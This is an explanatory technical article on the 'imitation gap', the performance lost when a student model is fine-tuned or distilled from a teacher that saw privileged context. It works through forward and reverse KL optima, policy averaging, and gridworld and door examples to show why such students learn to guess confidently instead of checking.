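# The imitation gap when fine-tuning on outputs produced with privileged context

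## Teachers that see more than their students

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the output its developers want. The human or machine that wrote those examples often had more information than the model will have in use. The imitation gap is the resulting loss of performance.

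Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about local history. The developer gives a first model the question "When did the old bridge close?" and a page from a newspaper archive, and it answers, "It closed in March 1974, after an inspection found cracks in the north pier." The developer then removes the page and trains a second model on only the question and answer. The answer is true and the page supports it, but the second model never gets the page, and it can't infer the date or the cause from the question alone.

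Some developers do this on purpose and call it context distillation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a paper about writing documents into a model's weights, describes the same procedure, in which a model answers a query with a context in its prompt and a student that gets only the query is trained on the answer. Other developers do this unintentionally.

### Terms and losses

In the example, the first model is the teacher and the second is the student. A teacher is the person, model or policy whose outputs or token probabilities serve as the training target. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which for a language model are tokens. The student must later act without the teacher's extra information, which is called the privileged context and written c. In the example, c is the newspaper page. Both models get the prompt x, and the output is y.

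A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token after the ones before. Supervised fine-tuning, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, adjusts the student's weights θ to make the stored answers more probable. The loss, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, give it, is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

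$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token t. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. In the bridge example, the largest contributions come from "March" and "1974", the words the student had the least basis for predicting. The formula does not include the context c, although c shaped every y. The loss for a given sentence is therefore the same whether its author looked the date up or invented it.

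When the teacher is itself a model, a developer can often read off its probability for every possible next token, and training can then compare whole distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same options v,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it changes when P and Q swap places. It is called forward KL when the teacher is P and the student is Q, and reverse KL when they are swapped. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between "closed" and "shut", while the student puts 0.99 on "closed" and 0.01 on "shut". The forward KL is then 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. Forward KL is larger here because it weights each word by the teacher's probability, which is high for "shut", whereas reverse KL weights by the student's probability,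 so a word the student rarely writes contributes little. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the standard terms, mode-covering for the behaviour forward KL produces and mode-seeking for reverse KL. Minimising forward KL on text sampled from the teacher amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that text.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that forward KL can go wrong when the student is too small to reproduce the teacher's distribution. In covering all of it, the student may give probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, and so hallucinate. This capacity problem differs from the one in the bridge example, where the student lacks the page. That student may be as large as its teacher, or even the same model, and making it larger would not supply the page.

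A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the statements to which it gives probability 0.7 are true. A calibrated model can still be ignorant. For example, a student that has no idea when the bridge closed may be perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability over the last hundred years in proportion to how often bridges close. But a sentence sampled from that student will name one year, without showing the reader how widely the probability was spread.

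### Whose text the student trains on

In the bridge example, the student trains on text it didn't write. This is off-policy training, and it has a well-known weakness even when teacher and student have the same information. During training, the student predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the stored answer. In use, it predicts from the tokens it has already generated, including any mistakes. One early error can therefore lead to partial answers unlike any in its training data, which make further errors more likely.

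Agarwal and colleagues took a remedy from research on imitation in robotics. In on-policy training, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every position of the student's text, so the student gets corrections in the situations it actually reaches. Their method can also mix the two regimes by setting the share of training sequences that the student writes.

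On-policy distillation as such needs no better-informed teacher. In the main experiments of *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) the teacher gets the same prompt and the same partial answer as the student. Privilege comes in with self-distillation, in which a model trains to match itself, or an earlier copy of itself, when that copy has extra context. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, illustrate it with a calculus problem. The student's prompt asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, which arrives at 14, and an instruction to understand that solution and then solve the problem independently. The teacher never writes its own solution, however. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher reads through it in a single pass, producing at each position the probabilities for the next token that follow from having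 the solution in view. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}D\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

To compute this loss, the developer samples a problem and its privileged context, has the student write an answer without that context, and sums the divergence between the informed and uninformed distributions at every token. The bar over θ means that the teacher's weights are treated as constant, so each training step moves only the student's side. The developer chooses the divergence D. Zhao and colleagues allow forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) uses forward KL, while Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, use reverse KL. Two papers on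 "on-policy self-distillation" may therefore use different objectives, so their results should be compared with some care.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a variant that scores only the tokens the student wrote. A token's score is the logarithm of its probability with c minus the logarithm of its probability without c. Training raises the probability of tokens that the solution makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely.

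Researchers commonly compare these methods with reinforcement learning on checked answers. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. The known answer is privileged information here too, but it affects the student only through the scores of attempts the student made without seeing it.

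### How privileged context gets into training data

Retrieval is the simplest way for a teacher to get context that its student lacks. Any pipeline that fetches a passage, has a model answer from it, and stores only the question and answer will produce examples like the one about the bridge.

Answer keys are a less obvious source of privileged context. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) train a model on its own reasoning to improve it. They use a few worked examples (ten, say) to prompt the model to write a rationale (a step-by-step argument) and an answer for every question in a large dataset. They keep the rationales that end in the correct answer, fine-tune the original model on them, and repeat with the improved model. The loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because the problems it fails add nothing to the training set.

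They get round this with a step they call rationalization. For each question the model got wrong, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and ask again for a rationale. One of their prompts asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, lists five choices, and marks "grocery cart" as correct. Reasoning backwards from a known answer is easier than finding it. If the new rationale reaches the marked answer, they add it to the training set and remove the hint from the stored prompt, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". This matters for the imitation gap because the hinted examples are the ones the model failed on unaided. The check on the final answer is also a much weaker test of these rationales than of ordinary ones, since the prompt already contained the answer. Later methods go further and show the teacher a complete worked solution,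 as in the calculus example.

A prompt can be privileged context. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, observed that instructions, examples and room for intermediate working all help a model, but only while they are in its context. For each task, they give the teacher detailed instructions and the student little more than the input. The teacher answers, a filter strips out its working, and the student trains to give the final answer directly. When adding eight-digit numbers, for example, the student must produce the sum without the column-by-column steps that the teacher wrote down first. Snell and colleagues note that, unlike in classical distillation, the teacher and student start with identical weights and differ only in their inputs and outputs. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) lists related cases,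 including the long system prompt that Askell and colleagues used in 2021 to turn a raw model into an assistant. Developers can distil that prompt into a new model's weights. Such an instruction is the same for thousands of inputs, whereas the newspaper page bears on one question. Context distillation shows that a student can absorb some privileged context, and which context it can absorb will partly depend on this difference.

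Another model's behaviour can also serve as c. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models and expose only the actions, so Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, put a strong agent's actions on customer-service and travel-planning tasks in the teacher's prompt. They do this in one of three forms: the full list of tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a short hint that the model under training writes after reading a successful run. In one of their methods, the student learns off-policy from the informed teacher's runs. In the other, the student acts, and the training objective combines the task reward with a reverse-KL penalty for departing from the informed teacher.

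The practice is older in robotics and simulated environments, where the simulator's designer has access to everything in it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists teachers that compute the shortest path from the environment's full connectivity graph, use semantic maps or the true layout of the world, or look ahead by simulating the future. Such teachers are convenient because they can supply a correct action at every step. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach in autonomous driving and legged walking, where an expert trained in simulation on the privileged state supervises a learner that gets only some of the inputs.

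Human teachers bring privileged context without anyone designing it. Swamy and colleagues note that a human driver may understand a scene more richly than the car's limited perception system does. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe airline staff who set profit margins using knowledge of seasonal patterns and outside events that the pricing data doesn't record. They distinguish this knowledge from disturbances that neither side observes, such as fluctuating operating costs, which are noise and give the expert no advantage. Similarly, when a person writes example answers for a language model, c includes whatever that person knows and the model does not. This is also the hardest kind of context to study, because a developer can put the newspaper page back into the prompt and measure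 the difference, but can't do that with a writer's unrecorded knowledge.

### What "imitation gap" names

Researchers define the imitation gap differently. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, define it as the mismatch between what the expert and the learner can observe. Weihs and colleagues use the term for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy the student learns. Shao and colleagues measure it as lost performance. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) connects the term, which comes from research on sequential decisions, to language models that learn from a privileged copy of themselves.

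From here on, "imitation gap" means the loss of performance caused by the missing information. It is measured as J(teacher with c) − J(student without c), where J is the average score on the task. A student can lack the teacher's context without any gap. If the second model already knew when the bridge closed, for example, deleting the page would not lower its score. A student may also trail its teacher because it is smaller or saw too few examples, and that shortfall doesn't count as part of the imitation gap. Training an identical student on the outputs of a teacher that had no privileged context shows how much of the shortfall has these other causes.

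Part of the gap may be impossible to close with any training method, since nobody can reliably date the bridge without the page or some other record of it. The rest arises because the student copies what an informed teacher does, when something else would serve an uninformed student better. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. The people reach for fruit that looks ripe and leave it on the branch if it feels too hard. The robot has no sense of touch, so if it copies them it will pick a lot of unripe fruit. It would do better to look at fruit that might be unripe from all sides before picking it, but the people never demonstrate this because they can feel the fruit.

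## Why the student learns to guess with confidence

We can calculate what the student ends up learning from an informed teacher's answers by slightly extending the bridge example. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains the question "When did the old bridge close?" thousands of times, about different towns that the prompt never names. The right answer is 1962, 1968, 1974 or 1981, each equally often. The teacher has the newspaper page for each town. It puts probability 0.96 on the right year, 0.01 on each of the three wrong years, and 0.01 on a fifth reply, to look the date up. The student gets only the question.

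A right year scores +1 and a wrong year scores −1. Looking the date up scores 0.8 because it gives the right answer but takes extra time. The training loss does not include any of these scores.

### The loss is lowest at the averaged teacher

Write q(y | x, c) for the probability the teacher gives to output y when it has both the prompt and the page. The averaged teacher weights these probabilities by how likely each page is, given the prompt:

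$$\bar q(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,c)$$

The teacher gives "1974" a probability of 0.96 if the page has that year and 0.01 if it has any other, so the average is (0.96 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.2475. The other three years have the same average. The teacher looks the date up with probability 0.01 whichever year the page has, so the average for that reply is also 0.01.

The student has to use one distribution π(y | x) for every town. Its expected log loss on this prompt is therefore

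$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\sum_{y}\bar q(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=H(\bar q)+D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first step works because π does not depend on c, so only the overall frequency of each output matters. The second step splits the sum into the entropy H of the averaged teacher, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, and the KL divergence between the averaged teacher and the student. Training can change only the divergence, which is zero when π equals q̄ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the averaged teacher.

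In the example, that lowest loss is 1.43. A student that looked the date up 96 per cent of the time and gave each year a probability of 0.01 would do far better on the task. But its expected log loss would be 4.56, so further training would teach it to stop looking things up.

Weihs and colleagues proved the result for imitation in general and named it policy averaging. Their proof covers any student whose observations are the same in situations that the teacher can tell apart.

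The same algebra gives the loss that remains. The log ratio between the informed teacher and the student splits into two parts, one between the informed teacher and the averaged teacher and one between the averaged teacher and the student. Averaging over pages gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi\big)=D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,\pi)+I(Y;C\mid X=x)$$

$$I(Y;C\mid X=x)=H(\bar q)-\mathbb{E}_{c}\,H\big(q(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

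The last term is the conditional mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning c reduces uncertainty about the teacher's output. Here the averaged teacher has an entropy of 1.43 and the teacher with its page has an entropy of 0.22, so the mutual information is 1.21. Its average over prompts is written I(Y;C|X). The term doesn't depend on the student's weights, so neither longer training nor a larger student can lower it. It is zero only when the teacher would behave the same way with every page possible given the prompt.

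*Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this to robots and divides the remainder further. Its teacher gets information about the future, while its student gets cached summaries of the camera images instead of the full present context. The divergence between teacher and student then has three parts: what the future information adds, what the summaries leave out, and how far the student is from the best imitation its inputs allow. If those inputs are fixed, training the student reduces only the third part.

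In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove the decomposition for self-distillation and report a measurement that fits it. When the teacher was a separate model with the same prompt as the student, the divergence between teacher and student fell steadily during training. When the teacher was a self-teacher that also had a reference solution, the divergence fell for a few steps and then levelled off near its starting value. A floor set by mutual information would produce that pattern, but the comparison is confounded because the self-teacher, as they define it, shares the student's current weights. Its target therefore moves during training, whereas the separate model stays fixed.

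The measured divergence also doesn't reliably show the size of the floor. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* attributes only 29.6 per cent of the divergence in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to the content of the reference solution. The rest comes from the prompt template and surrounding instructions, which are the same for every problem and which a student could in principle learn to match.

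A large remaining loss also doesn't mean that the student can learn much more from the teacher. *PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the task is to write T binary digits that are all the same. The student chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each position, so with ten digits it succeeds about once in 500 attempts. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's finished attempt and puts all its probability on that digit at every position. If the teacher writes its own answer with the same information, it always succeeds. But the student's earlier digits carry no information about the last one, so averaging the teacher's predictions over the possible last digits gives 0 and 1 equal probability, which matches what the student already does. The loss therefore stays at log 2 (0.69) per digit, and the student learns nothing.

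### The lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate policy averaging with a gridworld called 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of cells numbered from −N to N, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only i cells to either side but remembers what it has seen. Its best plan is to pick a direction, walk until an end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there.

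Imitation doesn't produce that plan. Until the student has seen an end, the teacher goes left in half of the situations that look identical to the student and right in the other half, so the student learns to choose at random at every step. If N = 10 and the student sees one cell ahead, the teacher needs 10 steps, and a student that commits to a direction needs 19 on average. The imitating student has to get nine cells from the start before it sees an end. This takes a random walk 81 steps on average, and the student needs an average of 91 steps in all.

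The even split at every step depends on which situations the training data contains. Weihs and colleagues sample them uniformly, so the student's earlier steps carry no information about the goal. If the data were instead recordings of the teacher's own walks, the first step would reveal the goal, and a student trained on them would treat its own random first step as evidence of where the goal is.

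They also tested the idea in two dimensions, with the goal in one of the four corners of a square. They varied how far the student and its teacher could each see, trained 25 students by behaviour cloning for each pair of ranges, and ran each student for 200 episodes. Students whose teachers saw exactly as far as they did came close to the best possible episode length. Performance dropped sharply when the teacher saw even slightly further, though the widest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students. Even with equal sight, results varied. In a separate count, all 25 runs came within 5 per cent of optimal at the shortest and longest ranges of sight, but only 52 per cent did at one range in between. Some of the shortfall in these experiments therefore comes from ordinary difficulty in training.

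### Guessing the page

The sum that defines the averaged teacher q̄ also gives a way to sample from it exactly. We draw a page c at random, according to its probability given the prompt, and then draw an answer from q(y | x, c), as the teacher would if it could see that page. A student that has matched the averaged teacher therefore behaves as if it had guessed the hidden fact and then acted as though it had observed it. This describes only the student's outputs, and the network need not carry out the two steps internally.

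The effect is easier to see in longer answers. Suppose the pages for 1974 give cracks in the north pier as the cause, and those for 1981 give a flood. The averaged teacher almost never combines 1974 with the flood, because no page does. Its answers are specific and their details support one another, but three in four are about another town's bridge.

The same argument applies to asking questions and looking things up. A well-informed person rarely needs to ask, so their example answers contain few questions, and a student trained on them asks just as rarely. In the bridge example, the teacher rarely needed to look up the date and did so 1 per cent of the time, so the student also looks it up 1 per cent of the time, whether or not it knows the date.

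This also makes the failure hard to notice. If a developer tries to put everything the teacher knew into the student's prompt but forgets one item, the student's output won't reveal the omission, because the student guesses the missing item and continues in the same tone.

### Two kinds of confidence

Such a student is calibrated, so calling it overconfident may seem odd. It gives each year a probability of about 0.25, and whichever year it writes is right about a quarter of the time.

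When asked what year something closed, the teacher writes "It closed in" and then a year, whatever the newspaper page in its context contains. The student can't see the page, so it learns an average of the teacher's answers across different pages. Only the year varies between those answers, so the student becomes nearly certain of the plain phrasing and uncertain only about the year. If the answers give four different years, the student picks one of the four and states it as plainly as the teacher would. To learn to write "probably 1974, but I would need to check", it would need examples in which a teacher wrote something similar, and a teacher that can see the page has no reason to.

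The uncertainty is visible in the model's probabilities at the token where the year begins, and anyone who asked the question twenty times would see the years vary. A user who asks once sees neither, and changing how the model picks its words doesn't help. If it always chooses its most probable reply, it will name a year every time, because each year has a probability of 0.2475 and looking the date up has a probability of 0.01.

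### How much of the gap is avoidable

The informed teacher averages 0.96 − 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.938. The averaged student is right with probability 0.2475 and wrong with probability 0.7425, so it averages 0.2475 − 0.7425 + 0.008 = −0.487. Without the page, the best policy is to look the date up every time, which scores 0.8. A guess that is right with probability p scores 2p − 1 on average, so guessing beats looking the date up only when p is above 0.9, and this student's guesses are right with probability 0.25.

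Write J* for the best score any policy can reach without the context. The imitation gap then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{J_{\text{teacher}}-J_{\text{student}}}_{1.425}=\underbrace{J_{\text{teacher}}-J^{*}}_{0.138\ \text{(unavoidable)}}+\underbrace{J^{*}-J_{\text{student}}}_{1.287\ \text{(avoidable)}}$$

About nine-tenths of the gap is avoidable. The missing page by itself costs 0.14, and copying someone who had the page costs another 1.29.

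The size of the avoidable part depends on the scores. If looking the date up scored −0.6, guessing would be the best policy available, at −0.5, and the averaged student would score almost as well. Training would produce the same student in both cases, because the loss doesn't include the scores. The avoidable part is large when an action would work well for an uninformed student but an informed teacher doesn't need it.

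Published examples of the imitation gap tend to have this structure. Vuorio and colleagues adapt a classic problem in which one of two doors hides gold, worth 10, and the other a tiger, worth −100. The agent can listen before choosing, which lowers its score by 1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. If listening always works, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the expert scores 10, an agent that listens scores 9, and the imitator opens a door at random and scores −45 on average. Of the 55-point gap between the expert and the imitator, 54 points are avoidable, and the other point is the unavoidable penalty for listening.

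Weihs and colleagues give another example, in which the safe option is a door that opens with a fixed ten-digit code and gives a reward of 1. Of the three other doors, one gives 2 and two give −2. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it, so an imitator without that knowledge picks among the three at random, for an expected score of −0.67. The imitation methods in their experiments scored −0.59.

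The closest experimental match to the bridge example is a task in which the student has to turn on a light. An agent must cross a 25-by-25 grid with ten walls to reach a goal in the far corner. The expert computes the shortest route from a complete map. With the lights on, imitation methods reached a reward of 0.96 out of 1. In a second version, the agent starts in the dark, with blank observations, and a single action turns the light on for the rest of the episode. The expert doesn't need the light to find its route, so it never turns the light on, and imitation reached only 0.11 on a grid of the same size. ADVISOR, the method Weihs and colleagues propose for combining imitation with reward, reached 0.45, so a better result was possible.

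### Reversing the divergence

Many on-policy methods minimise reverse KL. If the student had a single fixed target and enough capacity to match it, minimising either forward or reverse KL would give that target. With privileged context, the student has a different target for each c, so the optimum depends on which KL is minimised.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-OPD*, work out the reverse case for a single token:

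$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q_{\text{geo}})-\log Z$$

$$q_{\text{geo}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log q(y\mid x,c)\Big)$$

The optimum, q_geo, is a normalised geometric mean. It is computed by averaging the teacher's log probabilities over the pages, exponentiating the results, and dividing by their sum, Z. The remainder, −log Z, takes the place of the earlier mutual information term. It grows as the teacher's distributions for different pages overlap less, and the student can't reduce it.

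A geometric mean is high only for outputs that have a reasonable probability with every page. Each year has probability 0.96 with one page and 0.01 with the other three, so its geometric mean before normalising is 0.96^¼ × 0.01^¾ = 0.0313. Looking the date up has probability 0.01 with every page, so its geometric mean is also 0.01. The total is Z = 4 × 0.0313 + 0.01 = 0.1352, so the share of looking up is 0.01/0.1352, or 7.4 per cent.

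| Policy | Right year | Wrong year | Looks it up | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the page | 0.9600 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 0.94 |
| Averaged teacher (forward KL) | 0.2475 | 0.7425 | 0.0100 | −0.49 |
| Geometric mean (reverse KL) | 0.2315 | 0.6945 | 0.0740 | −0.40 |
| Best policy without the page | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

Reversing the divergence therefore moves the student in the right direction but leaves it guessing 93 per cent of the time. That figure also depends heavily on very small probabilities that no one chose deliberately. If the teacher gave each wrong year a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, and added the difference to the right year, the reverse-KL student would look the date up 31 per cent of the time. At 0.0001, it would do so 71 per cent of the time. If the wrong years stayed at 0.01 and the teacher offered to look things up only once in 10,000 replies,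 the student would look the date up 0.08 per cent of the time. In each case, the forward-KL student looks the date up exactly as often as the teacher.

The same sensitivity can do harm. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) derives the arithmetic and geometric optima for a student with several teachers, mathematically the same problem as one teacher with several possible contexts. In one case, an expert with nine-tenths of the weight gives the correct response a probability of 0.99, and a second teacher gives it a probability of ε. Under forward KL, the student's probability for the correct response can't fall below 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Under reverse KL, it goes to zero as ε does. With the ten possible responses the paper assumes, ε has to be around 10⁻¹⁸ before the correct response drops to one half. A response of 60 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is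 already that improbable.

### What the derivation assumes

The student matches the averaged teacher exactly only if it has enough data, it can represent any distribution over outputs, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. In practice, the student starts from pretrained weights, sees limited data, and often stops training early, so it ends up between its original behavior and the averaged teacher. Some methods also change the loss. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* notes that its proposition describes ordinary forward KL, whereas the self-distillation method it studies caps each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss.

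The bridge example also involves only a single choice. Over many tokens, errors can build up, and the reverse-KL optimum becomes harder to work out. Di and colleagues show that the optimum for whole responses is not the geometric mean taken token by token, because each token's weight also depends on everything that could follow it. They describe an expert, again with nine-tenths of the weight, that picks the correct first token with probability 0.99. It continues predictably after the correct token and at random after the wrong one. The second teacher picks every token at random. By their formula, the student's probability for the correct first token falls from 0.98 for responses of one token to about 0.85 for responses of forty, although neither teacher's token probabilities have changed.

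A more basic difficulty concerns P(c | x), the distribution of contexts given the prompt. In the bridge example it is a real frequency, since the same question has different answers in different towns. A mathematics dataset, however, usually pairs each problem with one reference solution. Taken literally, P(c | x) then puts all its weight on that solution, so the averaged teacher is the same as the informed teacher and the mutual information is zero. Yang and colleagues reply that the solution is still uncertain to the student, which can neither observe it nor deduce it from the problem. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* concedes that a sufficiently capable student could infer something about the solution from the problem, and limits its claim to information that the student doesn't recover. The second position is easier to defend, and it makes the amount of unrecovered information depend on the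 student as well as the data. Unlike the student in the bridge example, which lacks a fact, a student that could in principle derive the answer lacks the computation to do so.

The mismatch can also be reversed, with a student that knows more than its teacher. Suppose the teacher has no page and looks the date up 96 per cent of the time, giving each year a probability of 0.01, while the student already knows when every town's bridge closed. The loss is lowest when the student ignores what it knows and copies the teacher. It then scores 0.748, no better than the teacher, when it could have scored 1 by answering. Needless lookups are usually less dangerous than confident guessing, but they waste effort and can lead developers to underestimate what the model knows. A human writer knows more than the model about some subjects and less about others, so one set of example answers can teach the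 model to guess about the first and check needlessly on the second.

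## Which hidden context a student can recover

Whether a student can make up for a missing page depends on how the page relates to everything else the student gets. Varying the bridge example gives four cases.

The page is shared context if every question concerns the same town, because the teacher then has the same page each time. System prompts, personas and company handbooks are also shared context. The page is derivable context, like the solution to a mathematics problem, if the prompt includes the council's repair accounts and a reader could work out the closing date from them. It is revealed context if the student can open the archive partway through its answer. It is private context, like a medical record or the order of a shuffled deck, if the prompt never names the town and the student has no archive.

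| Context | How the student could get it | What imitation should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | From the training data as a whole | The student stores the context in its weights, and the gap can close |
| Derivable | By doing the computation | The student guesses until it can do the computation |
| Revealed | From later observations | The student guesses at first, and may mistake its own guesses for evidence |
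| Private | It can't | The student guesses in the teacher's tone, however long it trains |

### Context that every example shares

When the context never changes, the averaged teacher is the same as the informed teacher, and I(Y;C|X) is zero. Every training example also carries some evidence about the same hidden text, so the student may get thousands of chances to learn a few hundred words. Snell and colleagues relied on this when they distilled task instructions. *dOPSD* (2026) makes the same point about on-policy context distillation, a newer method whose hidden context is either an optimised system prompt or lessons drawn from a model's past solutions. Averaging over these contexts does little harm because the same prompt or lessons apply to many problems.

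Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, compared self-distillation with shared and with problem-specific context. When the teacher had a fixed system prompt, the student learned to behave as if it had the prompt too, without losing accuracy. On two benchmarks of conversational style, self-distillation converged faster than two reinforcement-learning methods that sampled the same number of answers. Self-distillation failed on mathematics, where the teacher's prompt held a different solution for each problem. The researchers' explanation is that teachers with different solutions pull the student in incompatible directions, and the geometric mean of these teachers is weaker than any of them. But adopting a style is also easier than getting better at mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the context.

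Even shared context can fail to transfer. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a new name. The teacher's prompt contained a short paragraph that began "You are EdgeRunner AI". After training, they asked the student 12 questions such as "Who are you?" without the paragraph, five times each. The student trained with ordinary on-policy self-distillation never gave the new name.

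The student had never written the name "EdgeRunner" during training either. The loss scored only the tokens that the student sampled, so training could make the old name less likely but never directly made "EdgeRunner" more likely. The fix was to put the paragraph in the student's prompt while it wrote half of its practice answers, and to remove it when computing the student's side of the loss. Every version with this change learned the name, and the best checkpoints gave it in 52 to 67 per cent of answers. The choice of loss probably contributed to the original failure, because forward KL over the whole vocabulary would have raised the name's probability wherever the student wrote "I am", whatever word it chose next.

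A hidden context can also have one part that stays the same across examples while the rest changes. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher a reference solution to each problem and the student only the problem. In two of their five tasks, every solution followed an unusual convention that the student's prompt never disclosed. One used base-nine arithmetic, in which (153 − 140) + (−3 − (−2 − (−8))) comes to 3 instead of 4. The other rotated the compass by 90 degrees. The details of each solution were specific to its problem, but the convention was the same throughout, so the student could learn it from many examples. Zuin, Huet and colleagues tested the student on new problems, where memorised answers would not help.

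They ran 1,200 training runs on two models, measuring acquisition (the gain in accuracy on the new task) and retention (the change in accuracy on five general benchmarks). On the two tasks with unusual conventions, training on answers the teacher wrote produced much more acquisition than training on answers the student wrote, with almost no loss in retention. On the other three tasks, the source of the answers mattered less. The difference on the first two tasks fits the result with the new name, since a model that calculates in base ten will rarely write a base-nine answer for its teacher to reinforce.

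The teacher's weights affected acquisition on every task. A self-teacher can keep its original weights or move part of the way towards the student's weights after each training step. A moving teacher benefits from what the student has learned but also takes on the student's errors. Acquisition rose with the rate of movement up to a point that varied by task, then fell. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions gave the highest acquisition on most tasks but did more damage to general ability. Plain imitation can therefore often teach a consistent rule contained in the context, but preserving the model's existing abilities is harder.

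### Missing information and missing computation

Consider the question "What is the smaller prime factor of 8,051?" and a teacher whose prompt contains the answer, 83. Claude Shannon's measures of information, which include entropy and mutual information, take no account of the work needed to draw a conclusion. The question determines the answer, so the entropy H(C|X) is zero, and mutual information can't exceed it:

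$$0\le I(Y;C\mid X)\le H(C\mid X)=0$$

A problem determines the final answer of a full worked solution and whether each step is valid, but not the author's choice of method or wording.

A real student may still not know the answer. If it must reply at once and spreads its probability evenly over ten primes including 83, its loss is log 10, or 2.30. If it can first try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, it reaches 83 on the 23rd division, and the loss can fall to zero. Extra working cannot bring the loss to zero when the student has to supply a town that the prompt never names.

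The earlier formula is still correct. For 8,051, the whole 2.30 falls in the divergence between the averaged teacher and the student, which training can in principle remove. But an actual student has limits. Write Π for the set of policies available to it, given its size and the number of tokens it may write before answering. The lowest divergence it can reach is

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\underbrace{I(Y;C\mid X)}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)}_{\text{missing computation}}$$

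Theorists have studied related quantities as "usable information." A larger model, or one that may reason for longer, has more policies available, so it can reduce the missing computation but not the missing information, I(Y;C|X). A developer can get a rough idea of which is missing by letting the student reason for longer before it answers. If its accuracy gets closer to the teacher's, part of what it lacked was computation. If it doesn't, the cause is less clear, because the problem may need more reasoning than the developer allowed.

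The teacher may also be a better model than the student. *DOPD* (2026) examines this by giving the privileged input to the teacher alone, to the student alone, or to both. When both have it, any advantage the teacher keeps must come from ability.

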